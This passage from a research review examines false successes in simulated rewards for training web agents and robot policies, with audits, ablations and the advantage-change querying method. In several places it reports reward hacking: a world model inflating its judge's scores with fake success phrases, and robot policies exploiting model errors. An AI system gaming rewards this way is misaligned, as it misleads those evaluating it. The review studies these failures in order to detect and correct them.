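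The simulator mislabelled between 4.4% and 14.0% of attempts, depending on the copy. Because each group has eight attempts, between 22.7% and 44.5% of groups contained at least one wrong label. Correcting the labels changed the advantages in 422 of the 434 affected groups. In the median affected group, the advantages changed by an average of 0.68, about as much as in the example where all eight attempts failed but one was labelled a success (0.66).

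In the other 12 groups, all eight labels were wrong in the same direction. Those groups contained 96 of the 938 wrong labels, so about a tenth of the simulator's errors had no effect on the advantages.

| Training method and number of updates | False successes per 1,024 attempts | False failures per 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator only, 30 updates | 37 | 8 |
| Simulator only, 60 updates | 118 | 11 |
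| Simulator only, 75 updates | 131 | 12 |
| A quarter of groups checked at random, 120 updates | 111 | 30 |
| A quarter checked, chosen by expected advantage change, 120 updates | 65 | 12 |

False successes more than tripled as the agent trained in the simulator, while false failures hardly changed. We would expect this pattern from GRPO, because it reinforces any shopping behavior that the simulator wrongly marks as successful. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatic verifiers, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

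Between updates 30 and 60, false successes more than tripled, from 37 to 118, while the agent's success rate in the real shop rose from 29.5% to 48.5%. The agent probably completes more purchases as it improves, which gives the simulator more chances to approve one wrongly. This could explain some of the growth in false successes, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Across the nine copies, false successes were 3 to 11 times as common as false failures. Correcting only the false successes removed 72% to 90% of the total error in the advantages, while correcting only the false failures removed 9% to 25%.

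False failures can also outnumber false successes. When Mao and colleagues replayed attempts from a simulated version of the game ALFWorld, they found 97 false failures and 45 false successes. Some groups in the web shop were also dominated by false failures. In one, the agent was looking for a tuxedo-themed shirt, and the simulator rejected four of the seven correct purchases.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) offers some evidence that wrong labels are less harmful than this suggests. It trained a model on programming tasks and flipped the pass-or-fail labels at random. The model's peak score was 0.892 when 5% of both passes and failures were mislabeled, and 0.899 when 15% were. When half of both were mislabeled, the labels carried no information about whether a program worked, but the peak was still 0.781. Because even useless labels allowed such a high score, the experiment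 could show only limited harm from smaller error rates.

A model also can't learn to exploit random flips, since every wrong program has the same chance of passing. But the shop simulator's errors depend on the agent's actions, so the agent can learn to cause more of them.

### True rewards with simulated pages

The audit measures errors in the advantages, which may or may not affect how well the agent ends up shopping. To test whether they do, Mao and colleagues took an agent that had trained for 150 updates and trained it for 30 more in two separate runs, one with simulated rewards and one with true rewards. The agent saw simulated pages in both runs. On 200 test tasks in the real shop, it succeeded on 51.0% after the run with simulated rewards and 60.0% after the run with true rewards.

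Both runs also used what Mao and colleagues call the history treatment. The real shop executed each action in the background, and the simulator wrote the next page from the session's real history instead of its own earlier pages. The agent never saw the real pages. This keeps the simulator from building on its earlier mistakes, so the result doesn't show how true rewards would perform with a simulator that relies on its own earlier pages.

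A second set of runs tested these parts separately. They started from an agent trained for 75 updates in the simulator and used the real shop for a random half of the groups. The table shows success rates in the real shop, with the pure-simulation run for comparison.

| What the real shop supplied | 90 updates | 120 updates | 150 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.5% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Rewards | 52.0% | 56.5% | 54.0% |
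| History for the simulator | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| History for the simulator, and rewards | 50.5% | 59.0% | 55.0% |
| Pages and rewards for the agent | 54.5% | 59.0% | 63.5% |

With true rewards but simulated pages, the agent did better than with pure simulation at updates 90 and 120, but not at 150. Giving it real pages as well produced the best final result, 9.5 points higher than with true rewards alone, so errors in the simulated pages also seem to have held the agent back.

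The history treatment alone ended 11.5 points below pure simulation, possibly because it made the pages inconsistent from the agent's point of view. The agent might see one list of products, click on one, and get a page that the simulator had written to follow a different list.

With the history treatment in place, Mao and colleagues also corrected each kind of error separately. After 150 updates, the agent's success rate was 45.0% with no corrections, 52.5% with only false failures corrected, and 60.5% with only false successes corrected. The 15.5-point gain from correcting false successes is the largest effect in these experiments, but part of it offsets the harm from the history treatment. The 60.5% success rate is only 4 points above that of pure simulation.

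Correcting both kinds of error gave 55.0%, which is worse than correcting false successes alone. The difference of 11 of the 200 test tasks may be chance, since it would be odd if the simulator's false failures helped the agent and each figure comes from a single training run. With 200 tasks, the difference between two independent success rates near 55% has a standard error of about 5 points, not counting variation between training runs. By the same standard, the 9-point gain in the first experiment is suggestive evidence and the 15.5-point gain is fairly strong evidence.

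The order of simulated and real training may matter too. An agent trained only in the real shop reached 63.5% after 150 updates. Agents that started with 30 real updates and then mixed real and simulated groups reached 64.5% to 68.5%, with 40% fewer real groups. The evidence that mixing is better is weak, because the all-real run had scored 66.0% at update 90, after the same number of real groups. An agent that switched completely to the simulator after 75 real updates ended at 58.5%.

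### Wrong pages and correct outcomes

Mao and colleagues also checked whether they could use visible mistakes in the simulated pages to identify wrong outcome labels. They took 512 attempts from the pure-simulation run and repeated the actions in the real shop. In 456 of them, the clickable options in the real shop differed from the simulated ones. Only 11 of the 512 outcome labels were wrong (seven false successes and four false failures). All 11 were among the 456 attempts with wrong options, but the other 445 had correct labels.

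A test that compared the pages would therefore have flagged 89% of the attempts, even though nearly all of those had the right outcome. An error in a page doesn't always change the outcome, because a list of search results can contain several wrong products and still include the one the agent buys.

The 2.1% error rate in this sample isn't directly comparable to the 4.4% to 14.0% in the larger audit. These attempts came from earlier training on different tasks. Also, 194 of them had no final score from the simulator and counted as failures, so they could not be false successes.

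Label accuracy can also be misleading. In another set of simulated tool-use tasks, Mao and colleagues compared a language-model judge with a programmed test of success. The two disagreed on 1,147 of 1,152 attempts, but in 139 of the 144 groups, neither method's labels varied within the group, so all advantages were zero under both. The example is extreme, since it covers only three tasks, and neither method was always right. In one task, the programmed test required a change even though the goal had already been met.

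### Advantage-change querying

Checking every outcome in the real shop would defeat the purpose of a simulator. Mao and colleagues developed a method called advantage-change querying to choose which groups to check. Each training update works as follows:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at each of 16 tasks in the simulator, which labels every attempt a success or failure.
2. A small classifier estimates the probability that each attempt's actions would succeed in the real shop. It is a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the simulated session, trained once on 13,248 earlier attempts with known outcomes.
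3. For each group, the method draws 128 sets of possible true labels from these probabilities. It calculates the advantages for each set and measures how far they are from the advantages under the simulator's labels.
4. The method replays the four groups with the largest expected change in the real shop and replaces their labels. The simulated pages stay in the training data.
5. GRPO trains on all 16 groups, including the 12 it hasn't checked.

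The score in step 3 is

$$q(G) = \frac{1}{128 \times 8}\sum_{m=1}^{128}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left|A_i(\tilde{\mathbf y}^{(m)}) - A_i(\mathbf y)\right|$$

where $\mathbf y$ is the simulator's eight labels for group $G$ and $\tilde{\mathbf y}^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th set of possible true labels.

Ranking groups by $q$ can give a very different order from searching for wrong labels. Suppose the simulator labels all eight attempts in one group as successes, and the classifier gives each a 0% chance of being a real success. All eight labels are probably wrong, but $q$ is zero because correcting them would not change the advantages. In another group, the simulator labels one attempt a success and the other seven failures. If the classifier gives the success a 10% chance of being real and the failures a 0% chance of being mislabeled, the expected number of wrong labels is only 0.9. But there is a 90% chance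 that checking the labels would change the advantages by an average of 0.66, so $q$ is about 0.6.

The table compares three ways of choosing which quarter of the groups to check. All runs ended after 120 updates, and the figures are success rates in the real shop on sets of 200 and 500 tasks.

| Groups checked | After 75 updates in the simulator, one run (200 / 500 tasks) | From the start of training, average of three runs (200 / 500 tasks) |
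|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.5% / 55.0% | 61.2% / 61.9% |
| Most expected label errors | 59.5% / 58.2% | 60.7% / 60.0% |
| Largest expected advantage change | 61.0% / 62.0% | 63.7% / 64.9% |

Advantage-change querying scored higher than random checks on both test sets in each of the three runs from the start of training, with an average gain of 2.5 to 3 points. This average is a more reliable estimate than the gain of 7 to 7.5 points from the single run that started in the simulator.

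The run with random checks in that single comparison may have been unlucky. When Mao and colleagues repeated the comparison with different budgets, checking an eighth of the groups at random gave 62.0% on the 200 tasks, a quarter gave 53.5%, and half gave 58.5%. More random checks shouldn't make the agent worse, so much of this variation is probably noise. With the smallest budget, random checks beat advantage-change querying, which reached 59.5%.

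Training was even less stable with a different language model as the agent. Two of the three methods collapsed in one of two training runs, to success rates of 9.0% with random checks and 7.0% with advantage-change querying, seemingly because the model's output didn't match the required format. Mao and colleagues also ran one preplanned comparison on 500 held-out tasks, using another training method. Advantage-change querying succeeded on 66.4% of them and random checks on 64.4%, but the difference is not statistically significant.

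The method finds useful checks mostly because groups with both successes and failures tend to change most. On recorded groups, random selection captured an average advantage change of 0.235, compared with 0.446 for choosing the groups with the most mixed simulated rewards and 0.471 for the full method.

This may explain why a neural network that predicted 91% of outcomes correctly led to a worse agent than a word-count classifier that predicted 74% correctly. It may also explain why the method captured 0.419 on ALFWorld, compared with 0.233 for random selection, even though the classifier trained on the web shop was no better than chance at distinguishing successes from failures there. The ALFWorld test used recorded attempts, though, and no agent trained on the corrected labels.

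Training the classifier also requires actions in the real shop. Labelling its 13,248 examples took up to 99,197 actions, nearly three times as many as one full training run with advantage-change querying. A classifier trained on only 1,024 examples needed at most 7,686 actions, and the agent did slightly better in the one run that tested it. Sharing a classifier across several runs also reduces the number of actions needed per run.

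### Correcting the scores of unchecked attempts

Real checks can also help correct rewards for attempts that nobody replays. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, did this for agents that write and run machine-learning experiments. Their world model saves time by predicting an experiment's score instead of running it. They run about 10% of the groups for real and use the results to fit a curve that makes the predicted scores more accurate without reversing the order of any two. They also give the real results more weight when the predictions are unreliable. With these corrections, training was three to four times faster than standard training, and its results were as good or better.

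But GRPO needs more than scores in the right order, because it compares each score with the group average. Mao and colleagues give the example of three attempts with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. The average is 0.6, so GRPO encourages the middle attempt. If the correction changes 0.8 to 0.2, the order stays the same but the average falls to 0.4, and GRPO discourages that attempt. Which update is right depends on the true reward. In one run, this kind of correction changed the advantages in 77 of 240 unchecked groups.

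After 75 updates in the simulator, choosing the real checks by expected advantage change also raised this method's success rate from 54.5% to 59.5% on the 200 tasks and from 60.4% to 62.8% on the 500, again in a single run.

### How Qwen-AgentWorld obtained its rewards

The web-shop agent trained only in the simulator did worse than the one trained in the real shop. However, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Qwen-AgentWorld* that simulated training can work better than real training. Their world models are large language models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of software environment, including command lines, search engines and phone apps. They use the larger model as the simulator for training other agents.

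Its claim to beat real training is based on a web search experiment. Zuo and colleagues trained two agents from the same starting model, one with simulated search results and the other with a live search engine. On WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents fill in tables with facts from the web, the starting model scored 34.0. During the first 60 training steps, the agent trained on simulated results reached 50.3 and the one trained on live search reached 45.6. Both runs were short, so the comparison doesn't show which agent would be ahead after longer training.

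The simulated results were deliberately unlike real ones. The simulator was instructed to leave complete answers out of the search summaries so that the agent had to open full pages. This less faithful simulation seems to have taught a more useful habit than live search did. The agent learned to open full pages about four times per task, up from 2.5, while the agent with live search cut back to about 1.5.

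The rewards didn't depend on the simulator's own opinion of whether the agent had succeeded. Zuo and colleagues define success differently for each kind of task, but always before the agent starts:

| Tasks | How the system defines success | Result of simulated training |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for facts in invented worlds | Answers extracted by a query from a database of 300 to 500 invented records | WideSearch: 34.0 to 50.3 |
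| Using software tools | A required final state, written into the simulator's instructions | MCPMark: 21.5 to 33.8 |
| Office and computer work | A generated list of conditions that the final result must meet | Claw-Eval: 65.4 to 69.7 |

The invented worlds offer the strongest protection against false successes because the correct answer is a fact in a database, which a convincing but wrong simulated page can't change. The protection is weaker for office and computer work, where a verifier checks the conditions using a simulated session. If the simulator wrongly shows that an email has been sent, the verifier may treat that condition as met.

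Without the special instructions, simulated training for software tools brought little or no gain. On one benchmark, Tool Decathlon, the score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 without the instructions but rose to 36.1 with them. The instructions also supplied details of the environment and planned obstacles, such as error messages, so we can't credit the improvement to better rewards alone.

The quality of the simulated responses also mattered. For office and computer work, using a general-purpose language model as the simulator raised the Claw-Eval score by 1.3 points, while using the specialized world model raised it by 4.3. On QwenClawBench, a related benchmark, the general-purpose model brought no gain and the specialized one added 7.1 points. If both runs used the same verifiers, which seems likely from the description but isn't confirmed, better simulated responses account for the difference.

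Training the world model created another false-success problem. A language-model judge scored the predicted responses, and the world model learned to raise its scores by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". An agent using such a simulator could receive a success message for an action that had failed. To counter this, Zuo and colleagues based a tenth of the reward on programmed checks and required exact matches where the correct response was known. They don't report how often a simulated success during agent training would have been a failure in the real environment.

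## Robots trained in generated video: judging success and knowing when to stop

Zuo and colleagues could score their search agents against answers they had fixed in advance, but a robot that practises in generated video has no such answers to be scored against. If its task is to put a bottle on a cabinet, the generated frames are the only record of where the bottle ended up, and they may be wrong.

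A physics simulator stores the position of every object, so a few lines of code can check whether a bottle is on a cabinet. Generated video contains only pixels. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *WorldArena 2.0*, a benchmark of world models for robots, that applying a simulator's success check to a generated attempt requires first reconstructing the objects' positions reliably.

The policies in these experiments are mostly vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction as input and output arm movements. They first learn by copying human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then improves them. In a typical system, one practice attempt inside a video generator goes like this:

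1. The policy receives a frame and outputs a short series of movements.
2. The generator produces the frames that should follow.
3. A success predictor takes the video so far and outputs the probability that the robot has finished the task.
4. If the probability passes a threshold, the attempt ends as a success. Otherwise the policy continues from the newest frame until it reaches a step limit.

A false success can occur when the generator shows the bottle landing on the cabinet although the same movements would really have dropped it, or when the predictor labels an accurate video of a failed attempt as a success.

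### A success predictor with a threshold of 0.5

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *World-Env* and tested it on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. They used four groups of ten tasks (Goal, Object, Spatial and Long), with only five demonstrations per task. Their starting policy was OpenVLA-OFT, an existing vision-language-action model.

Xiao and colleagues' predictor samples 32 frames from the video and feeds them to a general-purpose vision-language model, along with the question of whether the robot has completed the task. A small network, the reward head, then turns the model's internal representation into a probability that the task is complete. They trained the reward head on recordings in which each step has a label for whether the task was complete by then.

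The attempt ends once the probability exceeds 0.5, and the probability at that step is the reward. The policy makes eight attempts from the same start, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven.

Xiao and colleagues prefer a probability to a yes-or-no label because the policy can then still learn from eight failures or eight successes. But this also removes a safeguard present in the web shop, where eight identical labels did no harm even when all were wrong, because the advantages were zero. Here, if all eight attempts fail and the predictor gives one of them 0.4 and the others 0.1, that one gets an advantage of +0.3. This helps if the robot came closer to finishing on that attempt, but the difference may be noise, because the reward head learned from labels for completion, not progress.

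The table shows the predictor's precision and recall at different thresholds. The counts in the last two columns assume a test set of 40 videos, 14 of them successes, which is consistent with the published percentages.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | False successes among 26 failures | Successes missed among 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 1.0 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.764 | 0.928 | 4 | 1 |
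| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.928 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.846 | 0.785 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.642 | 1 | 5 |

If the test set was that small, the false-success rate is very uncertain, because two errors in 26 failures are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 24%. Precision also depends on how often the policy succeeds. With the same error rates, precision would fall to about 75% for a policy that succeeds on 20% of its attempts, so about a quarter of the attempts counted as successes would be failures. Because a single reading above 0.5 ends an attempt, a long attempt also gives the predictor many chances to report a false success.

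*VLAW* (2026) also reports that a vision-language model was too generous when asked for a plain yes or no, judging many failed attempts successful. Counting an attempt as a success only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 removed a large share of these errors. In World-Env's test, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would remove one false success but miss four more real ones. That test measures only the predictor, so it doesn't show which threshold would train the better policy.

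### Removing one part at a time

World-Env's ablations are among the few that vary the video and the reward separately. The video generator normally trains on the demonstrations and on extra recordings, including failures, of the starting policy acting with some added randomness. The reward head can be replaced with the vision-language model's yes-or-no answer. The table gives success rates in the real LIBERO simulator.

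| Extra recordings | Trained reward head | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.4 | 75.2 | 73.2 | 42.2 |
| No | Yes | 68.8 | 76.4 | 74.4 | 43.8 |
| Yes | No | 79.8 | 81.8 | 78.4 | 44.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.4 | 86.6 | 87.6 | 57.8 |

On Spatial, dropping the trained reward head lowers the score from 87.6 to 78.4. Adding random noise to every generated image lowers it only to 85.4, and randomly changing the colours lowers it to 87.0. With 500 test attempts, a difference of about 2 points could be due to chance. These results fit the claim that rewards matter more than image quality.

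But dropping the extra recordings lowers the score to 74.4, further than dropping the reward head does, which counts against any simple rule that rewards matter most. Successful demonstrations contain no clumsy movements, and Xiao and colleagues found that a generator trained only on these demonstrations misplaces the arm and the objects after such a movement. Noise, by contrast, degrades the image without misplacing the bottle.

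The two parts also depend on each other. On Spatial, the reward head adds 1.2 points with the poorer generator and 9.2 with the better one. On Long, it adds 1.6 and 13.2. An accurate predictor is of little use if the video it receives shows the wrong outcome. (The reward head also learned from recordings of the policy's own attempts. If the ablation withheld those from it too, part of the drop comes from a worse reward.)

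The poorer generator also had worse image scores. Without the extra recordings, its LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference between images, rose from 0.056 to 0.139. So pixel fidelity can be informative when it falls because the model hasn't learned what an action does.

Xiao and colleagues also compared their system with RIPT-VLA, which trains in the LIBERO simulator itself, so its frames and success labels are correct. RIPT-VLA averaged 79.2% across the four groups, and World-Env 79.6%. World-Env's training procedure largely follows RIPT-VLA's, although its rewards are probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. The result suggests that the remaining errors in World-Env's video and rewards hardly reduced its performance on these tasks.

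### Undoing a finished task

Most of these policies have no way to signal that they have finished. In LIBERO, this usually goes unnoticed because the simulator detects success and ends the episode, but nothing does that in a real kitchen. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, the robot puts a wine bottle on top of a cabinet, keeps moving, and spoils the result.

Five existing policies all scored 6 to 16 points lower when they ran to the step limit and only tasks still complete at the end counted as successes. OpenVLA-OFT's average fell from 74.9% with a true stop signal to 63.1% without one, so it undid roughly one in six of its successes. It lost 17 points on Goal and Long but less than half a point on Object.

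World-Env's policy, which used its own success predictor to decide when to stop, also averaged 74.9% in this test, 11.8 points above OpenVLA-OFT. Most of that advantage seems to come from stopping rather than from a better policy, because the difference was only 4.7 points when both had a true stop signal. Giving OpenVLA-OFT the same predictor, with no further training, would have separated the two effects.

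The predictor was also an imperfect substitute for the true signal. On Spatial, World-Env's policy scored 87.6% in the main comparison and 78.4% when it relied on the predictor. Some attempts probably ended too early, and others continued after the task was done.

These errors occur during deployment, unlike the training errors in earlier sections. A false ending during deployment stops the arm on one attempt but doesn't change the policy, as it would during training. The predictor also receives real camera images during deployment, so the generator's mistakes no longer matter.

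The stopping rule may affect the ablation figures too. OpenVLA-OFT scored 84.2% on Spatial before any reinforcement learning, higher than all three reduced versions. Either training in a weakened system made the policy worse, or those versions ran without a true stop signal. Xiao and colleagues don't specify which stopping rule they used.

Training can contribute to the problem by ending each attempt as soon as it succeeds, because the policy then never practises what to do afterwards. *WoVR* likewise excludes all steps after the first detected success from the policy update. A system could instead let the attempt continue and reward the robot only if the bottle is still in place at the end. The generator would then have to produce more frames, with more chances for error.

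### Successful grasps that never happened

People usually record robot demonstrations for imitation, so most recordings show successes. A video model trained on them can learn that objects rise when a gripper closes near them, whether or not the gripper has hold of them. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *World-VLA-Loop* that existing models, including Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2, often show a success after a movement that missed the object in reality. Near misses are the hardest cases because a small error in the gripper's position barely changes the image but turns a success into a failure.

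*World4RL* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave four video models the actions from a recorded attempt in which a robot failed to pull a coffee cup. Three of the models generated a successful pull, and only World4RL's own model showed the failure. One of the three, iVideoGPT, had nearly the same image quality as World4RL by one standard measure (an FID of 18.7 compared with 17.1, where lower is better). In an example from *WMPO* (2025), where a robot has to slide a square piece onto a stick, the generated video was accurate until the last frame, which didn't show the piece getting stuck. *WMPO* describes such errors as relatively rare on its validation data.

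Liu and colleagues addressed the problem by training Cosmos-Predict 2 on both successful attempts and near misses. They collected 35,000 recordings across 23 simulated tasks, then added about 50 successes and 50 near misses for each new task.

The test was to give the model recorded actions and check whether the predicted outcome matched the real one. In the table, "video" is the outcome visible in the final generated frames, and "reward" is the outcome predicted by the model's reward head. Each figure comes from 50 attempts.

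| Task | Video matches real outcome | Reward matches real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Object, task 1 | 92% | 88% |
| Object, task 2 | 90% | 90% |
| Goal, task 1 | 94% | 90% |
| Goal, task 2 | 78% | 76% |
| Spatial, task 1 | 86% | 88% |
| Spatial, task 2 | 94% | 94% |
| Real robot, place a cup | 90% | 94% |
| Real robot, push a cube | 84% | 78% |

The images scored well on structural similarity to the real frames, averaging 0.91, where 1 means identical. But about one generated video in nine ended with the wrong outcome, and on one task more than one in five did.

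The video and reward columns average 88.5% and 87.25%. Even a success predictor that read the generated frames perfectly would have agreed with reality only about 88.5% of the time, so improving the predictor alone could add very little. The figures don't separate false successes from false failures, which matters because a policy learns to repeat false successes.

### Predicting the reward inside the video model

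World-Env's predictor is separate from its generator. Liu and colleagues instead attached a small reward head to the video model's own latent representation and trained the two together:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{video}} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat r_t - r_t)^2$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, $r_t$ is the recorded reward, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts. The value of $\lambda$ depends on how much noise the diffusion model is removing at that point in training. An attempt counts as a success if the predicted reward exceeds 0.9.

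Since the reward error also adjusts the video model, the model has a reason to represent whether the gripper is really holding the cup. Removing the reward head made the video worse:

| Version | Object, task 1 | Object, task 2 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Without the reward head | 68% | 70% | 80% |
| Without near misses in the data | 60% | 66% | 54% |

These figures again measure how often the generated video ends with the right outcome. Without the reward head, they fall by 24, 20 and 10 points. In HarmonyDream's much smaller model, giving rewards more weight also improved the predicted movement of a lever. Recordings of near misses made an even larger difference than the reward head, as recordings of failures did in World-Env.

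Liu and colleagues also tried a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, as the success predictor on the same generated videos. Its answers matched the real outcomes 84%, 58% and 84% of the time, compared with 88%, 90% and 94% for the reward head. They then trained policies with rewards from either the reward head or a closely related vision-language model. On the first Object task, the policy reached 97.9% with the reward head and 93.9% with the vision-language model. On the second, the results were 91.9% and 88.0%. Both policies had started at 73.9%.

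The small gap on the second task is surprising if the vision-language model used for training was also right only about 58% of the time. The gap may have been small because the model was too strict. If half of the 50 test attempts were successes, a predictor that recognized only 4 of the 25 successes and rejected every failure would also score 58%. Its rewards would be rare but always for real successes. A predictor with the same score that labeled nearly every attempt a success would be much more harmful.

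Policies trained in the LIBERO simulator with true frames and true rewards had success rates of 98.2% to 98.8%, averaged over whole task groups. Policies trained in generated video reached 91.9% to 100% on individual tasks. The two setups differ in both video and reward, so this comparison can't separate how much each contributes to the remaining gap.

In the real-robot experiments, the first round of training produced a policy that clearly exploited the model. The task was to push a cube into a dustpan, but the policy learned to move the gripper in front of the cube because the model wrongly predicted the effect of this movement. Liu and colleagues recorded the new policy on the real robot, added the recordings to the model's training data and trained again. Success on the cube task rose from 26.7% at the start to 40.0% after the first round and 53.3% after the second. Success on the cup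 task rose from 13.3% to 36.7% and then 50.0%. Each figure is based on 30 physical attempts and has a standard error of up to 9 points, but the overall gains are large.

### Shortening the path to success

A success usually comes at the end of an attempt, when the generated video has accumulated the most errors. Liu and colleagues left out LIBERO's Long tasks, which take 300 to 400 frames, because by then the image had become too blurry to tell whether the robot had succeeded.

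*WoVR* reduces the problem by starting some attempts from recorded frames near a critical moment, such as just before the policy tends to fail. The generator then has to predict a few dozen steps instead of a few hundred before the outcome is clear. With policies first trained on a single demonstration per task, WoVR raised success on the Long tasks from 13.8% to 35.8%. WMPO, which doesn't start attempts partway through, stayed at 13.8%. The two systems also use different video models, and WoVR updates its model with recordings of the improved policy, so the later starts may explain only part of the difference.

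WoVR's training formula makes early false successes more influential. It averages the update over the steps before the first detected success, so each step in a short attempt counts for more. If a false success is detected at step 50, each step in that attempt gets four times the weight of a step in a failed attempt that runs for 200 steps.

*WoVR+*, a follow-up from October 2026, divides long tasks into stages. Each imagined attempt starts from a recorded state at the beginning of a stage, and the reward depends only on completing that stage. If a policy completes a task with four equally difficult stages 30% of the time, it completes each stage about 74% of the time, and only about 40% of full attempts reach the last stage. Starting a quarter of the attempts at each stage gives all four the same amount of practice. On a real four-stage task, packing a phone, success rose from 30% to 75%.

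This approach needs a success predictor for every stage. If a predictor classifies a phone halfway into its box as a success, the policy can learn to leave it there, and the next stage's training may never include starting with the phone in that position.

*RISE* (2026) uses a value model to score each short series of actions by the progress visible in the imagined frames, and the policy learns from those scores. The method therefore doesn't need to predict an ending, but imagined progress can be false, just as a predicted ending can.

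### Comparing sources of reward

Jin and colleagues trained policies in seven video world models, using three kinds of reward: a small image classifier trained on 3,000 simulated attempts, a vision-language model with no special training, and the similarity between the generated frame and a picture of the goal. The table shows success rates in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator, averaged over the seven world models, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

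| Training | Click a bell | Adjust a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Trained classifier | 63.2% (52.5–75.0) | 62.8% (56.3–70.7) |
| Vision-language model | 57.6% (48.4–69.4) | 60.3% (57.0–65.0) |
| Similarity to goal image | 60.7% (50.8–72.1) | 60.9% (58.0–66.0) |
| Real simulator and its own reward | 87.3% | 78.9% |

The choice of world model mattered more than the choice of reward. With the trained classifier, the best and worst world models were 22 points apart on the bell task, while the three reward types differed by less than 6 points on average. WoVR came first on the bell task and Ctrl-World came first on the bottle task under all three rewards. The reward still made a large difference for some models. RoboScape, for example, fell from 68.8% with the classifier to 55.5% with the vision-language model.

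All three rewards can be wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a correct one would add. Jin and colleagues warn against using the last row to measure this. Training in the simulator also replaces the generated video with correct dynamics, so the row doesn't isolate the effect of a correct reward. One way to get closer would be to replay the imagined actions in the simulator and use the true outcome as the reward, as Mao and colleagues did in the web shop.

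The scores in the table are also somewhat too high, except perhaps the imitation policy's, because each trained policy is the best of several checkpoints, chosen on the same test episodes that produced its score. Each setting had only one training run.

Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues (2025), in *DiWA*, came closer to isolating the effect of the reward. Their world model works in latent states, like DreamerV3's, and they trained it on six hours of a person operating a simulated robot arm without a set task. For one comparison, they also trained the model on the true positions of objects. They then trained some policies in it with rewards from a learned success classifier, and others with rewards from a fixed rule applied to the model's predicted object positions. The rule often led to better policies, although the world model was the same. The predicted positions could still be wrong,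 so even the rule's reward wasn't the true one.

Another experiment kept the same classifier but changed the world model. Learning was faster and more stable with the model trained on object positions than with the one trained on images alone, so better dynamics also helped.

The classifier's input also made a large difference. With 50 demonstrations per task, a classifier that used the world model's latent states had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.98. One that used single images had the same recall but a precision of only 0.41. For every 100 frames that really showed a success, the first would wrongly accept about 12 others and the second about 141. DiWA's imagined attempts run to a fixed length and give a reward at every step, so a robot that finds a wrongly accepted position can keep collecting reward by staying there.

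To limit this exploitation, Chandra and colleagues penalize the policy for moving too far from the behaviour it learned from demonstrations. Average success across eight tasks rose from 55% to 84% with the penalty, without more practice in the simulator. A policy trained without the penalty succeeded often in generated video but much less in the actual environment. It may have exploited errors in the learned dynamics, the classifier or both.

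In another experiment, Chandra and colleagues used no generated experience. They labelled the original recordings with the image classifier and trained a standard offline algorithm on them, but every run diverged. They attribute this partly to false rewards, which spread to other states through the value estimates. They also cite the scarcity of successful behaviour in the recordings and errors in estimating the value of unfamiliar actions.

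## Tests that expose reward and termination errors

Checking the outcome of each robot attempt shows how often a generated video goes wrong, but not whether the dynamics, the reward head or the continuation head caused the error. Several tests can distinguish these causes. The easiest need only recordings that the model didn't train on, while the most informative require running actions in the real environment.

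### Counting reward events

Suppose one step in 500 carries a reward. A head that always predicts zero is right on 99.8% of steps, although it misses every reward. Counting events avoids this problem. The tester picks a threshold, such as half of a typical reward, and treats every prediction above it as a predicted event. Each predicted event can match at most one real event. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matched events}}{\text{predicted events}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{matched events}}{\text{real events}}$$

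If there are 100 real events and the head predicts 80, of which 60 match, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. A head that always predicts zero has a recall of zero. Both figures are necessary because recall doesn't count false predictions. DreamSmooth's accuracy measure was a form of recall, so it couldn't reveal the rewards falsely predicted in Crafter.

A reward predicted one step late usually does little harm, so the test should allow a timing tolerance and report recall at several tolerances. If recall rises quickly as the tolerance widens, the model predicts the events at the wrong time. If recall stays low, the model misses the events. But a wide tolerance also produces matches by chance. A model that predicts events at random on 10% of steps has a 61% chance of placing at least one within four steps of any given real event.

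In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) trained a deterministic model and a diffusion model on the same Atari recordings and used a separate detector to read rewards off the generated frames. They compared each model's recall of reward events with the recall of equally frequent predictions placed at the wrong times. In *Freeway*, the deterministic model recalled 9% of the events and the diffusion model 94%. Allowing timing errors of up to eight steps recovered few of the events that the deterministic models missed, so those events were mostly absent or unreadable rather than late.

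Low recall also predicted where switching to a diffusion model would help. Before seeing four of the results, Liu and Tang recorded a rule that the switch would clearly reduce the error in predicted return only in games where the deterministic model's recall was below 50%. The rule was right all four times, including one game where it predicted no clear improvement.

Event counts ignore predicted rewards below the threshold. A head that adds 0.05 to each of 500 unrewarded steps predicts 25 points of false reward but no events, so the tester should also sum the predicted reward on steps with no real reward. For the events themselves, *Perception into Imagination* (2026) sums the predicted reward from one step before the first real reward to one step after it. This sum includes reward that the head spreads over neighbouring steps, and it shows how much of the real reward the head predicts.

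### Comparing survival curves

A survival curve shows what share of episodes is still running after each number of steps. To test the continuation head, compare the observed curve $S$ with the predicted curve $\hat S$:

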